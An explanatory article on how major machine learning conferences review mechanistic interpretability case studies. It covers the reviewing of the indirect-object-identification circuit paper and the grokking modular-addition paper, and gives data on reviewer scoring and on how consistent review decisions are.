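# How reviewers at major machine learning conferences judge mechanistic interpretability case studies

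## What is a circuit case study, and how do conferences review one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as reverse-engineering, in which the researcher tries to recover the procedure that a trained network follows. Many papers in the field are case studies, which explain one behaviour in one or a few models without proposing a general method. A typical case study picks out a small subset of the model's components and connections, called a circuit, and presents evidence that this subset carries out the behaviour.

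Researchers submit many of these papers to three general machine learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In computer science, a conference paper often counts as much as a journal article does in other fields, so the judgments of a few reviewers matter a good deal to these researchers.

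### One sentence inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token's position. In each layer, components read these lists and add to them. Some components work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the last word can copy information about an earlier name to that position. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 144 attention heads. At the end, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next.

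In the unfinished sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Researchers call the task of predicting it indirect object identification (IOI). If a model gives "Mary" a score, or logit, of 15 and "John" a score of 11, the logit difference is 4, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Models exponentiate logits to turn them into probabilities, so "Mary" is about 55 times as probable as "John" (e⁴ ≈ 55). These scores and all the numbers in the table below are invented.

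| Run (invented numbers) | Mary | John | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence, intact model | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Original sentence, one head ablated | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Swapped sentence, intact model | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Swapped sentence, the head's activity copied from the original run | 13 | 14 | −1 |

Ablation removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value, such as its average over many other sentences. In the second row, the researcher ablated one head, and the logit difference dropped from 4 to 1. The model evidently relied on that head, but the drop alone is not enough to determine what the head does.

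Activation patching is a more specific test. The researcher writes a second sentence that changes only the giver's name, "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", so the answer becomes "John". The researcher then runs the model on the second sentence but replaces one head's activity with that head's activity on the original sentence. In the last row, this moves the score from −4 to −1, which is 3 of the 8 points that separate the two sentences. The head's activity must therefore depend on who gave the drink, and that information affects the answer.

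Either test can give misleading results. In *Circuit Discovery*, Yao and Prakash (2024) describe backup heads in GPT-2 small that become active only when researchers ablate the heads that normally copy the name. A researcher who ablates an important head may therefore see little change and wrongly conclude that it does nothing.

The researcher finds a circuit by repeating such tests across the model, and then on the connections between components. Yao and Prakash treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains 26 heads in seven classes, according to *Week 8*, a Northeastern course page on circuits. To check a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full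 model's behaviour.

### Pretrained models, toy models and methods

The IOI paper is a case study of a pretrained model, which somebody else trained on ordinary text for general use. The behaviour is interesting because the researchers did not create it, but a circuit for one sentence pattern covers a tiny part of what the model does. Case studies can also use large models. Yao and Prakash also discuss an analysis of how Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers identified 45 heads that accounted for 80% of the scores on the answer letters. In October 2024, Yao and Prakash still listed that paper as unpublished.

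In a toy-model study, the researcher trains a small network on an artificial task to study fully how it works. Yao and Prakash summarise one by Brinkmann and colleagues, published in 2024 at ACL, a language-processing conference. The network had six layers with one attention head each, and 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann's team trained it on 150,000 examples to find the path from the root of a tree diagram to a goal, and it got 99.7% of 15,000 unseen examples right. They found that it works backwards from the goal, climbing roughly one step per layer. Researchers rarely have an explanation this complete for a pretrained model. But nobody uses the network for anything, and the study doesn't establish whether a large language model does something similar.

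Method papers also contain circuits, but use them as test cases. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, proposes statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit and whether the circuit is minimal. The paper applies these tests to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits hard-coded into a model met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. A reviewer can judge such a paper by how well the method performs across the six circuits or against a rival method, whereas the reviewer of a case study has to decide how much a single finding is worth.

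### From submission to decision

At ICLR three to five reviewers read each submission. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, collected more than 19,000 papers from the 2024 and 2025 conferences and found that about two thirds had exactly four reviews. Each reviewer lists strengths, weaknesses and questions, grades the paper for soundness, presentation and contribution, and gives an overall rating. The ratings in 2025 had these meanings, paraphrased from the scale that *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) reproduces:

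| ICLR rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Clear rejection, the lowest rating |
| 3 | Rejection, because the paper falls short |
| 5 | Just under the line for acceptance |
| 6 | Just over the line for acceptance |
| 8 | A good paper that ICLR should accept |
| 10 | An outstanding paper that ICLR should showcase |

The threshold lies between 5 and 6, and reviewers can't choose a score between the two, so each has to lean toward acceptance or rejection. The average scores in Kargaran and colleagues' data fit this, at 4.79 for rejected papers and 6.26 for papers accepted as posters, the ordinary form of acceptance. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) confirmed from the scores that ICLR used the same six values from 2022 to 2025. ICLR changed them to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for 2026, so a 4 from that year is roughly comparable to a 5 from 2025. ICML's 2026 form runs from 1 to 6, with the threshold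 between 3 (weak reject) and 4 (weak accept).

After the first reviews come out, the authors write a rebuttal, often with new experiments. According to ICLR's 2025 reviewer guide, the conference differs from most others in letting authors revise the paper during the discussion phase. ICML's 2026 instructions allow three turns (rebuttal, reviewer's follow-up, authors' follow-up) of at most 5,000 characters each.

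At ICLR 2025, reviewers left 75% of ratings unchanged after rebuttals, raised 23% and lowered 1%. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which crosses the acceptance threshold. Kargaran and colleagues found that 55.7% of papers whose average rating rose were accepted, compared with 7.8% of those whose average did not change. Part of that gap must exist because better papers are easier to defend, and Kargaran and colleagues claim only a correlation.

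An area chair, a senior reviewer who weighs the reviews, then recommends a decision. The area chair has real discretion over papers near the acceptance threshold. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) examined 27,142 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 and placed 10,416 of them in a borderline band around the score at which a paper had a 50% chance of acceptance. The chance of acceptance rose from roughly 12% at the bottom of the band to 86% at the top. Senior area chairs, who each oversee several area chairs, help settle the hardest cases.

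Area chairs can also go against the scores. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that many area chairs argued for papers their reviewers disliked, and often succeeded. Others found serious flaws in highly rated papers after the rebuttal, and those papers were rejected. For a case study with mixed reviews, the decision note can matter more than the average score.

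### What the guidelines ask of a narrow study

ICLR's 2026 guide tells reviewers to determine what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is. On significance, it tells them to consider, "Does it contribute new knowledge and sufficient value to the community?", and adds that this need not mean state-of-the-art results. This helps case studies, which seldom report such results. But the guide doesn't define "sufficient value", so each reviewer has to decide what it means.

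ICML separates the two issues more firmly. Its 2026 form includes the note "Soundness is distinct from impact", with the explanation that a paper can be technically sound even if its contribution is modest. Under significance, reviewers consider whether the scope of impact is broad or specialised "and is that appropriate for the contribution". The overall recommendation combines the two. A 5 (accept) requires a paper to matter a great deal to one sub-area of AI, or at least moderately to two or more. A 4 is for solid papers with weaknesses that limit their impact, and the form gives "limited evaluation" as an example. A careful circuit study of one small model could therefore get the top score for soundness and still receive a 4 overall.

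Under NeurIPS's 2026 guidelines, reviewers consider whether claims are well supported, whether the work advances understanding "in a demonstrable way", and whether authors are honest about its weaknesses. ICML goes further, saying that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished for being up front" about limitations. A reviewer who follows this should not mark a paper down merely because its authors acknowledge studying a single model, but may still find that one model is too few to support the paper's claims.

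The three conferences' 2026 review criteria contain no rule for single-model studies. The closest provision is a new NeurIPS category, "Concept & Feasibility", for highly novel ideas with "scope beyond what can be validated in a single paper". An author might submit a circuit in GPT-2 small there as proof that reverse-engineering language models is feasible, but the category sets a high bar for originality and significance and is meant for papers that could change paradigms or practice. It therefore suits the first demonstration of a new kind of analysis far better than another application of a known one. Most case studies would presumably go into the "General" category, where the ordinary criteria apply.

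ICLR also limits what reviewers may request. They can ask for more experiments, but these "should not significantly change the content of the submission" and should serve to validate its existing results. Testing a known circuit on new prompts easily fits within that limit. Finding a second circuit by hand in a larger model could amount to a second paper, so a reviewer who makes acceptance depend on it is stretching the rule. The 2026 guide also excuses authors from comparing their work with papers published in the two months before the deadline or available only as preprints.

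### Which reviews the public can read

ICLR publishes nearly all of its review record on OpenReview, a public reviewing website, including reviews, author replies and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers. In 2021 it kept reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors opted in. Ibrahim and colleagues excluded NeurIPS when looking for rejected papers to study because its public record covered only accepted ones. ICML's 2026 policy is to publish reviews of accepted papers and of rejected papers whose authors opt in.

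NeurIPS and ICML reviews are usually public only if the paper was accepted, so most of the objections they show, such as complaints about a tiny model, did not lead to rejection. Objections that led to rejection are visible mainly at ICLR. A count of objections drawn from public reviews therefore over-represents ICLR and would be a poor way to compare the three conferences.

Even ICLR's record has gaps. OpenReview shows only the final version of each review, so when a reviewer changes a score after the rebuttal, the new score replaces the original. Kargaran and colleagues could track changes because they had saved the scores on release. Earlier versions of the papers remain public, so readers can compare the first submission with the revision, but they can't always tell whether the authors added an experiment in response to a reviewer or had already planned it. Private discussions between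 reviewers and area chairs are harder to recover. In 2025, NeurIPS's chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end the discussion with authors, then stayed silent or critical in private.

During the ICLR 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and leaked the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR (2026) reported in its retrospective that it reset all scores to their pre-rebuttal values, froze discussion and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. A low public score from that year may therefore come from a reviewer whom the authors had already persuaded.

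### How much of one decision is chance

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the NeurIPS 2021 programme chairs had a random 10% of submissions reviewed twice. They assigned each of these submissions two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random into two committees. The committees did not know about the experiment, but the submitting authors did, and they answered each set of reviews separately.

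The two committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%) of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews came out. If both had accepted papers at random at their average rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35.1% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), so their decisions were more consistent than chance, but only moderately. Overall disagreement was this low partly because both committees rejected most of the papers. Acceptances were much less consistent than rejections. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, whereas a paper rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. For 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

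Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might go either way, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for those marks, disagreement fell to 16.0%. The 882 papers also include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, which count as agreement. Excluding those papers instead raises disagreement to 26.6%.

There are only estimates for ICLR, which has no comparable experiment. Huang, an independent researcher, built a statistical model of ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of papers. The model gave 21.9% when tested against the NeurIPS data with four reviewers per paper, while the real figure was 26.6%, so the ICLR estimate is probably low. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) reports that if ICLR 2026 had accepted papers strictly by average score, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by one level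 would have flipped about 30% of decisions.

All these figures cover machine learning as a whole. Circuit papers may fare worse than average, since NeurIPS's chairs concede that even experienced reviewers struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming, though they do not name interpretability. Either way, a single acceptance or rejection is weak evidence of what reviewers as a group think of a kind of work. The written objections, and whether different reviewers raise the same ones about different papers, are better evidence.

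## What did the ICLR 2023 reviewers object to in the indirect-object-identification paper?

Reviewers of *Interpretability in the Wild*, the indirect-object-identification (IOI) paper, objected to the paper's definition of the task, its method of scoring the circuit, and claims that went further than the evidence. ICLR accepted the paper and asked the authors to rewrite those claims. Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien, Arthur Conmy and colleagues wrote it at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

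### How the circuit picks a name

Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small follows a three-step procedure. It finds the names that have appeared so far ("John", "Mary", "John"), discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. The 26 heads divide this work among seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Look from the second "John" back to the first |
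| Previous-token heads | 2 | Add to each word information about the word before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Look from the second "John" to the word after the first |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry a signal to avoid "John" to the end of the sentence |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | Push the score for "Mary" down |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

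The process starts at the second "John". From there, duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it, which they can find because the previous-token heads have marked that word as following "John". Both types of head record at the second "John" that the name has repeated and where it first appeared. The S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) copy this information to the last word, where it makes the name movers attend less to the first "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its score.

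Wang and colleagues also tested what the S-inhibition heads carry, which could be the repeated name, its position, or both. They patched in these heads' activity from altered sentences. The average logit difference was 3.55 at the start. It fell to 1.77 when they reversed only the information about the name, and to −0.99 when they reversed only the information about position, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing both gave −3.16. A simple sum fits these results well:

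logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as +1 in its original form and −1 when reversed, and a random name counts as 0. The average error was 7% of the starting value. Position matters more than twice as much as the name, although the authors could not fully explain how the model represents position.

### Finding the heads with path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes one head's activity and lets the change spread through everything downstream. It can show that a head matters without showing which later component used its output. Wang and colleagues developed a narrower version, path patching, which tests a single connection between a sender and a receiver:

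1. Run the model on an IOI sentence, and on a similar sentence with no repeated name, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Anna gave a drink to".
2. Run the IOI sentence again with the sender's activity taken from the other sentence and every other head frozen at its original activity. Record what now reaches the receiver.
3. Run the IOI sentence once more, replacing only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and measure how far the logit difference moves.

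The authors averaged each result over more than 200 sentence pairs. They built the sentences from 15 templates, each in two name orders, with 100 first names and short lists of common places and objects.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first patched the direct connections to the output, which revealed the name movers and their negative counterparts. They then looked for what controls the name movers' attention. An attention head compares a query at its own position with keys at earlier positions, and this comparison determines where it copies values from. Four heads had a strong effect on the name movers' queries, and patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four the S-inhibition heads. Their values depended mainly on two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, and the induction heads'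 keys depended on the two previous-token heads.

The authors did not expect to find backup heads. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. They kept the eight backups with an effect above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resembled name movers, and two copied both names. The authors also called one duplicate-token head and two induction heads "fuzzy" because their attention patterns were harder to interpret. By the authors' description, about seven of the 26 heads fit their assigned class only loosely.

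Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small has backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. There is some reason to doubt this. In a discussion of *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recorded with three of the authors, one commenter noted that Conmy had mentioned backup heads in GPT-Neo, which others believed was trained without dropout.

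### What the three validity tests found

The authors evaluated the circuit with three tests, all based on the average logit difference, F. For the full model M, F(M) was 3.56.

Faithfulness is the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average score, M is the full model, and C is the circuit with all other heads ablated. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's average score. But a simpler circuit with about half as many heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1. The authors had included the extra heads because they found, using path patching, that these heads affect the output, although a circuit can match the model's average score without them.

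Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms that can each do the whole task. A circuit containing only one of them would be perfectly faithful, but if that mechanism were ablated, the circuit would fail while the model could still do the task. The authors therefore removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the model M, and measured |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|. For a complete circuit, this gap should be small for every possible K.

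There are far too many sets to try them all, so the authors first removed random sets of heads or whole classes, and the gap stayed small. They then built K one head at a time, looking for heads with a large effect, and found sets for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, so the authors could not tell what the circuit was missing. Their simpler circuit did clearly worse than this one on random sets and whole classes, but about as badly under the head-by-head search.

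The minimality test checks whether every head in the circuit is necessary. For each head, the authors looked for a set of other heads to remove first so that removing that head too would make a clear difference. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original score, but some effects were tiny. For two of the backup heads, the score moved only from 0.45 to 0.41.

The circuit also contains only attention heads. The authors left the MLPs, which process each position separately, running throughout as black boxes. When they ablated every MLP except the first layer's, the model's logit difference fell to −1.1, so the heads evidently can't do the task by themselves. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between words but leaves much of the processing along the way unexplained.

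### Sentences designed to fool the model

If the model looks for the name that does not repeat, then repeating both names should confuse it. The authors tested this by adding a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and John's gift. As a control, they made the extra sentence about John instead. The model's results were:

| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name scored higher |
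|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of "John" | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of "Mary" | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The control shows that the damage comes from repeating "Mary", as expected from the circuit, and not from the extra sentence itself. The authors say that one of them thought of the idea in only an hour, but they admit that someone could have found such simple examples without the circuit.

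The result is also evidence that the three-step procedure is not a full explanation. With both names repeated, the procedure would discard both and have nothing left to output, but the model preferred "Mary" about three quarters of the time. The authors noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, but did not fully understand what was happening.

### The reviewers' objections

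A researcher who helped with the rebuttals later wrote that the paper originally defined IOI as completing sentences like the one about John and Mary with "Mary". An anonymous reviewer, listed on OpenReview as jy1a, pointed out that this was wrong, because the authors had measured whether the model scores "Mary" above "John", which is a weaker requirement. The researcher remembers that the authors only made this clear near the end of the process, thanks to a critical reviewer's persistence.

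The reviewer was right, and the paper's results show that the difference is large. On standard IOI sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's probability was only 0.49. The wrong name was far less likely, so most of the remaining probability must have gone to words that were neither name. "The" would be a natural continuation, and the authors noted that "a dog" is plausible after "gave a bone to".

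The definition also limits what the circuit can explain. If a component raised the scores of "Mary" and "John" by five points each, the logit difference would not change, and path patching would miss the component. The circuit therefore explains how the model scores one name above the other, but not why it predicts a name at all.

Papers still describe the task in the looser way. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes IOI as a task where the expected next word is "Mary", and reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of its prompts right. That is almost 20 percentage points below the figure Wang and colleagues got by comparing two names. The gap could come from a stricter definition of success, such as requiring "Mary" to be the model's top choice, or from a different set of sentences.

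Reviewer jy1a also questioned the use of averages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference over all sentences before comparing the circuit with the model, which allows errors in opposite directions to cancel. Suppose the model scores 4 on each of two sentences, and the circuit scores 7 on one and 1 on the other. Both average 4, so the circuit looks perfectly faithful even though it is off by 3 on each sentence. Averaging the absolute errors would reveal this.

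The researcher who helped with the rebuttals thinks the authors chose the right measure, arguing that an explanation of good performance need not account for random variation. But the researcher concedes that the circuit does not score well on absolute errors. The authors reported that the logit difference varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about 40%, and that they had no good explanation for this. They thought the model probably uses slightly different circuits for different templates. The reviewer had therefore found a real limitation of the 87% figure, which describes the circuit's average behaviour and gives little information about any single sentence.

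ICLR's programme chairs wrote to the authors that the reviewers' major concerns were a limited discussion of limitations and a few overstated or poorly supported claims. They asked for "a stronger and more critical limitation discussion" and for substantial rewriting to either justify each claim or tone it down.

The chairs did not list the model's size or the paper's focus on one behaviour among the major concerns, though individual reviewers may have mentioned both. The chairs asked for narrower claims, which the authors could provide without finding a second circuit or moving to a larger model. This fits the distinction ICML's review form now draws between soundness and impact, since a narrow study can be sound as long as its claims are equally narrow.

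The preprint hints at what the reviewers may have objected to, although they may have read a different version. Wang and colleagues wrote in their closing discussion that they had "isolated, understood and validated" a set of heads, but a few pages earlier they had reported that the circuit badly failed a completeness test. In their main paragraph on limitations, they wrote that they did not understand several components, including what determines the S-inhibition heads' attention, and that GPT-2 small is orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models. They did not mention the failed test or the small set of templates there, though they acknowledged "remaining gaps" in the abstract.

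The abstract also presents the work as evidence that people can understand large machine learning models mechanistically. That is a big generalisation from one sentence pattern in GPT-2 small. The authors had taken a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and again found a small set of heads that affected the output directly, but some of these heads did not attend to the two names, which suggested more complicated behaviour. There is no record of a reviewer singling out the abstract's claim, which is still on ICLR's website.

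### What changed, and when

The surviving abstracts of *Interpretability in the Wild* differ in ways that might look like a response to review. The abstract on ICLR's website describes a circuit of 28 heads and a task that "requires logical reasoning". The abstract from a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on machine learning safety, where the paper was also presented, has the same wording. The preprint's abstract has 26 heads, calls IOI simply "a natural language task", and drops "projections" from the list of methods.

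The dates rule out ICLR's reviewers as the cause. The events ran in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September 2022 | Deadline for submitting papers to ICLR |
| 1 November 2022 | The authors post the preprint, with 26 heads |
| 5 November 2022 | ICLR releases its reviews |
| 18 November 2022 | Last day for authors to revise papers during the discussion |
| 12 December 2022 | Discussion between authors, reviewers and area chairs ends |
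| 21 January 2023 | ICLR announces its decisions |
| 1 March 2023 | Deadline for final versions |

The review and decision dates come from ICLR's conference calendar, and the rules on revision from ICLR's *Author Guide* (2022). The preprint came out four days before the authors could have read their ICLR reviews, so those reviews can't have prompted the new head count or the milder description of the task. Workshop reviewers or colleagues could have suggested these changes, or the authors could have made them on their own.

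The abstracts on the two conference websites are probably the older ones, even though both conferences took place after the preprint appeared. ICLR let authors change their titles and abstracts during the discussion, but a website can keep the original text after a paper is revised. The 28-head abstract is therefore unreliable evidence of what ICLR finally published.

By the time they posted the preprint, the authors had also found a more serious mistake of their own. In early versions, the averages they used for ablation came from IOI sentences with the same template. All of those sentences repeat a name, so the averages still contained the information that a name had been repeated, though not which one. As a result, ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads seemed to have little effect, although these heads are central to the proposed explanation. The authors switched to averages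 over sentences without a repeated name. This may have affected which heads they counted, but the dates alone are not enough to tell.

The timetable also limited what the authors could do about the objections reviewers did raise. They had less than two weeks to revise the paper after the reviews appeared. They could keep arguing their case until 12 December, but any further rewriting had to wait for the final version. Clarifying a definition or softening a claim is feasible on that schedule, but tracing a second circuit by hand would have been much harder.

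### Did the review make the paper better?

According to the researcher who helped with the rebuttals, the review process considerably softened several strong claims besides the definition of the task. Reviewer jy1a's two critical comments (the original review and a reply to the rebuttal) impressed the researcher and improved their opinion of academic peer review in general.

This is the recollection of one researcher who helped defend the paper. That makes the praise for the reviewers more credible in one respect, since a paper's defenders have little reason to exaggerate how right its critics were. The authors' own figures also support the most specific claim, that the original definition was wrong. The broader claim is harder to assess because the researcher does not list the other statements that changed.

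Another interpretability researcher, who considered the paper one of the best of 2022, found it hard to read and guessed that trying to conform to peer review had made it somewhat worse. Both opinions could be right, because added qualifications can make a paper more accurate but harder to follow.

Neither the reviewers nor the authors could have settled every doubt at the time. The researcher who praised the review also considers the circuit incomplete, partly because of results from causal scrubbing, a stricter test that Redwood developed after this work and partly in response to it. The researcher and the authors also have reservations about the choice of task. The authors called their approach "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. They had picked IOI largely because it looked easy to interpret, and they warned that it is probably unrepresentative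 of what language models do. Rewriting the paper could not fix that, but authors can disclose such a problem frankly in a limitations section.

### Was it the first of its kind at a major conference?

According to the same retrospective, the IOI paper and a toy-model study of grokking (a network's sudden shift from memorising examples to solving new ones), both at ICLR 2023, were the first mechanistic interpretability papers at a top conference. If so, the reviewers had no earlier paper of this kind to compare the IOI paper with, which might help explain why they concentrated on definitions and claims.

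The claim is hard to accept as it stands, given two earlier papers that the IOI paper cites. In a NeurIPS 2020 paper, Vig and colleagues changed the activity of neurons and attention heads in language models to trace the sources of gender bias. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2021), Geiger and colleagues swapped internal activity between inputs to test whether a network carries out a proposed series of steps, a method very close to activation patching. Both papers fit the usual definition of mechanistic interpretability.

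Part of the disagreement is about who belongs to the field. A commenter on *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* suggested that safety researchers had not engaged deeply with work by Geiger, Icard and Potts, and might be rediscovering some of it. But the comment was about causal scrubbing, and Wang and colleagues did cite Geiger's 2021 paper.

The IOI circuit may well have been the first end-to-end circuit for a language task in a pretrained model to pass review at one of the three conferences. Yao and Prakash write that before 2022 researchers mostly studied particular features or neurons, and did not trace the whole circuit behind a task. The IOI circuit was probably not the first well-understood circuit in a real model, since Nanda called it "maybe the third example". The paper's reviewers would have known the general approach of changing a network's internal activity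 to see what happens, but they had much less precedent for deciding whether 26 heads amounted to an explanation.

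## How do toy-model studies fare when reviewers ask what they show about real models?

Toy-model studies can do very well at these conferences, even though the networks they explain aren't used in practice. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers. ICLR 2023 selected the paper for an oral presentation and placed it in its top 25%. Acceptance doesn't guarantee that an explanation is right, however, since ICML later accepted two papers that explained the same kind of toy network in conflicting ways.

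### How a small transformer adds

In grokking, a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns to solve new ones, long after its training accuracy has reached 100%. OpenAI researchers reported this in 2022, and other groups soon proposed competing explanations.

Nanda and colleagues studied grokking in addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. They trained a transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

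The trained network places each number on a circle and adds the angles. An ordinary 12-hour clock gives a smaller example. Suppose the sum is 9 + 5, which should come to 2. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. It then combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(270° + 150°) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

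sin(270° + 150°) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The right answer scores 1, and its neighbours, 1 and 3, score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate them reliably from the right answer.

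The network gets around this by using several circles at once, each with a different step size, or frequency. On a second clock where each hour is 150° instead of 30°, the neighbours land far from the right answer:

| Candidate for 9 + 5 | 30° clock | 150° clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads by 1 instead of 0.13. The network that the authors studied most closely used five frequencies.

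Several kinds of evidence supported this account. A sum of five cosine waves, one for each frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from those scores made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else cut its loss (a measure of error) by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency.

The network's first layer encoded a sixth frequency that later layers barely used, and Nanda wrote in 2022 that he didn't know why. He and his coauthors nevertheless wrote in the abstract that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm.

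### Watching the circuit form

Once the authors knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could go back and look for them earlier in training. They defined two progress measures:

- Restricted loss is the network's loss when the researcher keeps only the five key frequencies in its output. It falls as the general algorithm improves.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the researcher removes those five frequencies and keeps the rest. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

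These measures divided training into three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network built most of the general algorithm while its test results did not improve. The authors attribute the later jump in test results, known as grokking, to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The general algorithm needs less total weight than memorisation, so the penalty eventually removes the memorised answers that were harming results on new pairs. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also describes grokking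 as a three-stage process in which weight decay prunes unneeded frequencies.

The measures are limited because a researcher has to understand the finished network before computing them. They explain a jump that has already happened, and the authors acknowledge that they could not predict when one would occur.

### From forum post to conference paper

Nanda had published a long, informal account of the research online in 2022, which was much broader than the paper. He argued that grokking is closely related to phase changes, meaning sudden improvements at some ability during training, and demonstrated this on several tasks, including five-digit addition and spotting repeated sequences. He also speculated that the smooth learning curves of large models are sums of many small phase changes, and discussed what the work might mean for AI safety. He labelled these sections with his level of confidence.

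The paper concentrates on modular addition and the two progress measures, and puts the other tasks and a discussion of more realistic applications in an appendix. In the main text, the authors warn that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks, that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

Looking back, Nanda thought that submitting to ICLR had made the writing, ideas and experiments "much better and clearer", though he regretted that some of the more interesting speculation had ended up in an appendix. He found the process tedious and gave much of the credit for the improvements to Lawrence Chan, who did nearly all of that work.

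It is hard to say how much the reviewers contributed. According to the paper's contribution statement, co-author Jacob Steinhardt suggested framing the work around progress measures. Chan checked how far the results held for other random seeds, architectures and moduli. The 2022 post already contained a version of excluded loss. Much of the improvement may have come from preparing the paper for review, before any reviewer read it.

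The abstract also changed. The version on ICLR's website ends with the claim that the work shows "it is possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks", while the version in the paper ends with a narrower conclusion about how grokking happens. ICLR's chairs requested this sort of change for the IOI paper, but there is no evidence that a reviewer requested it here.

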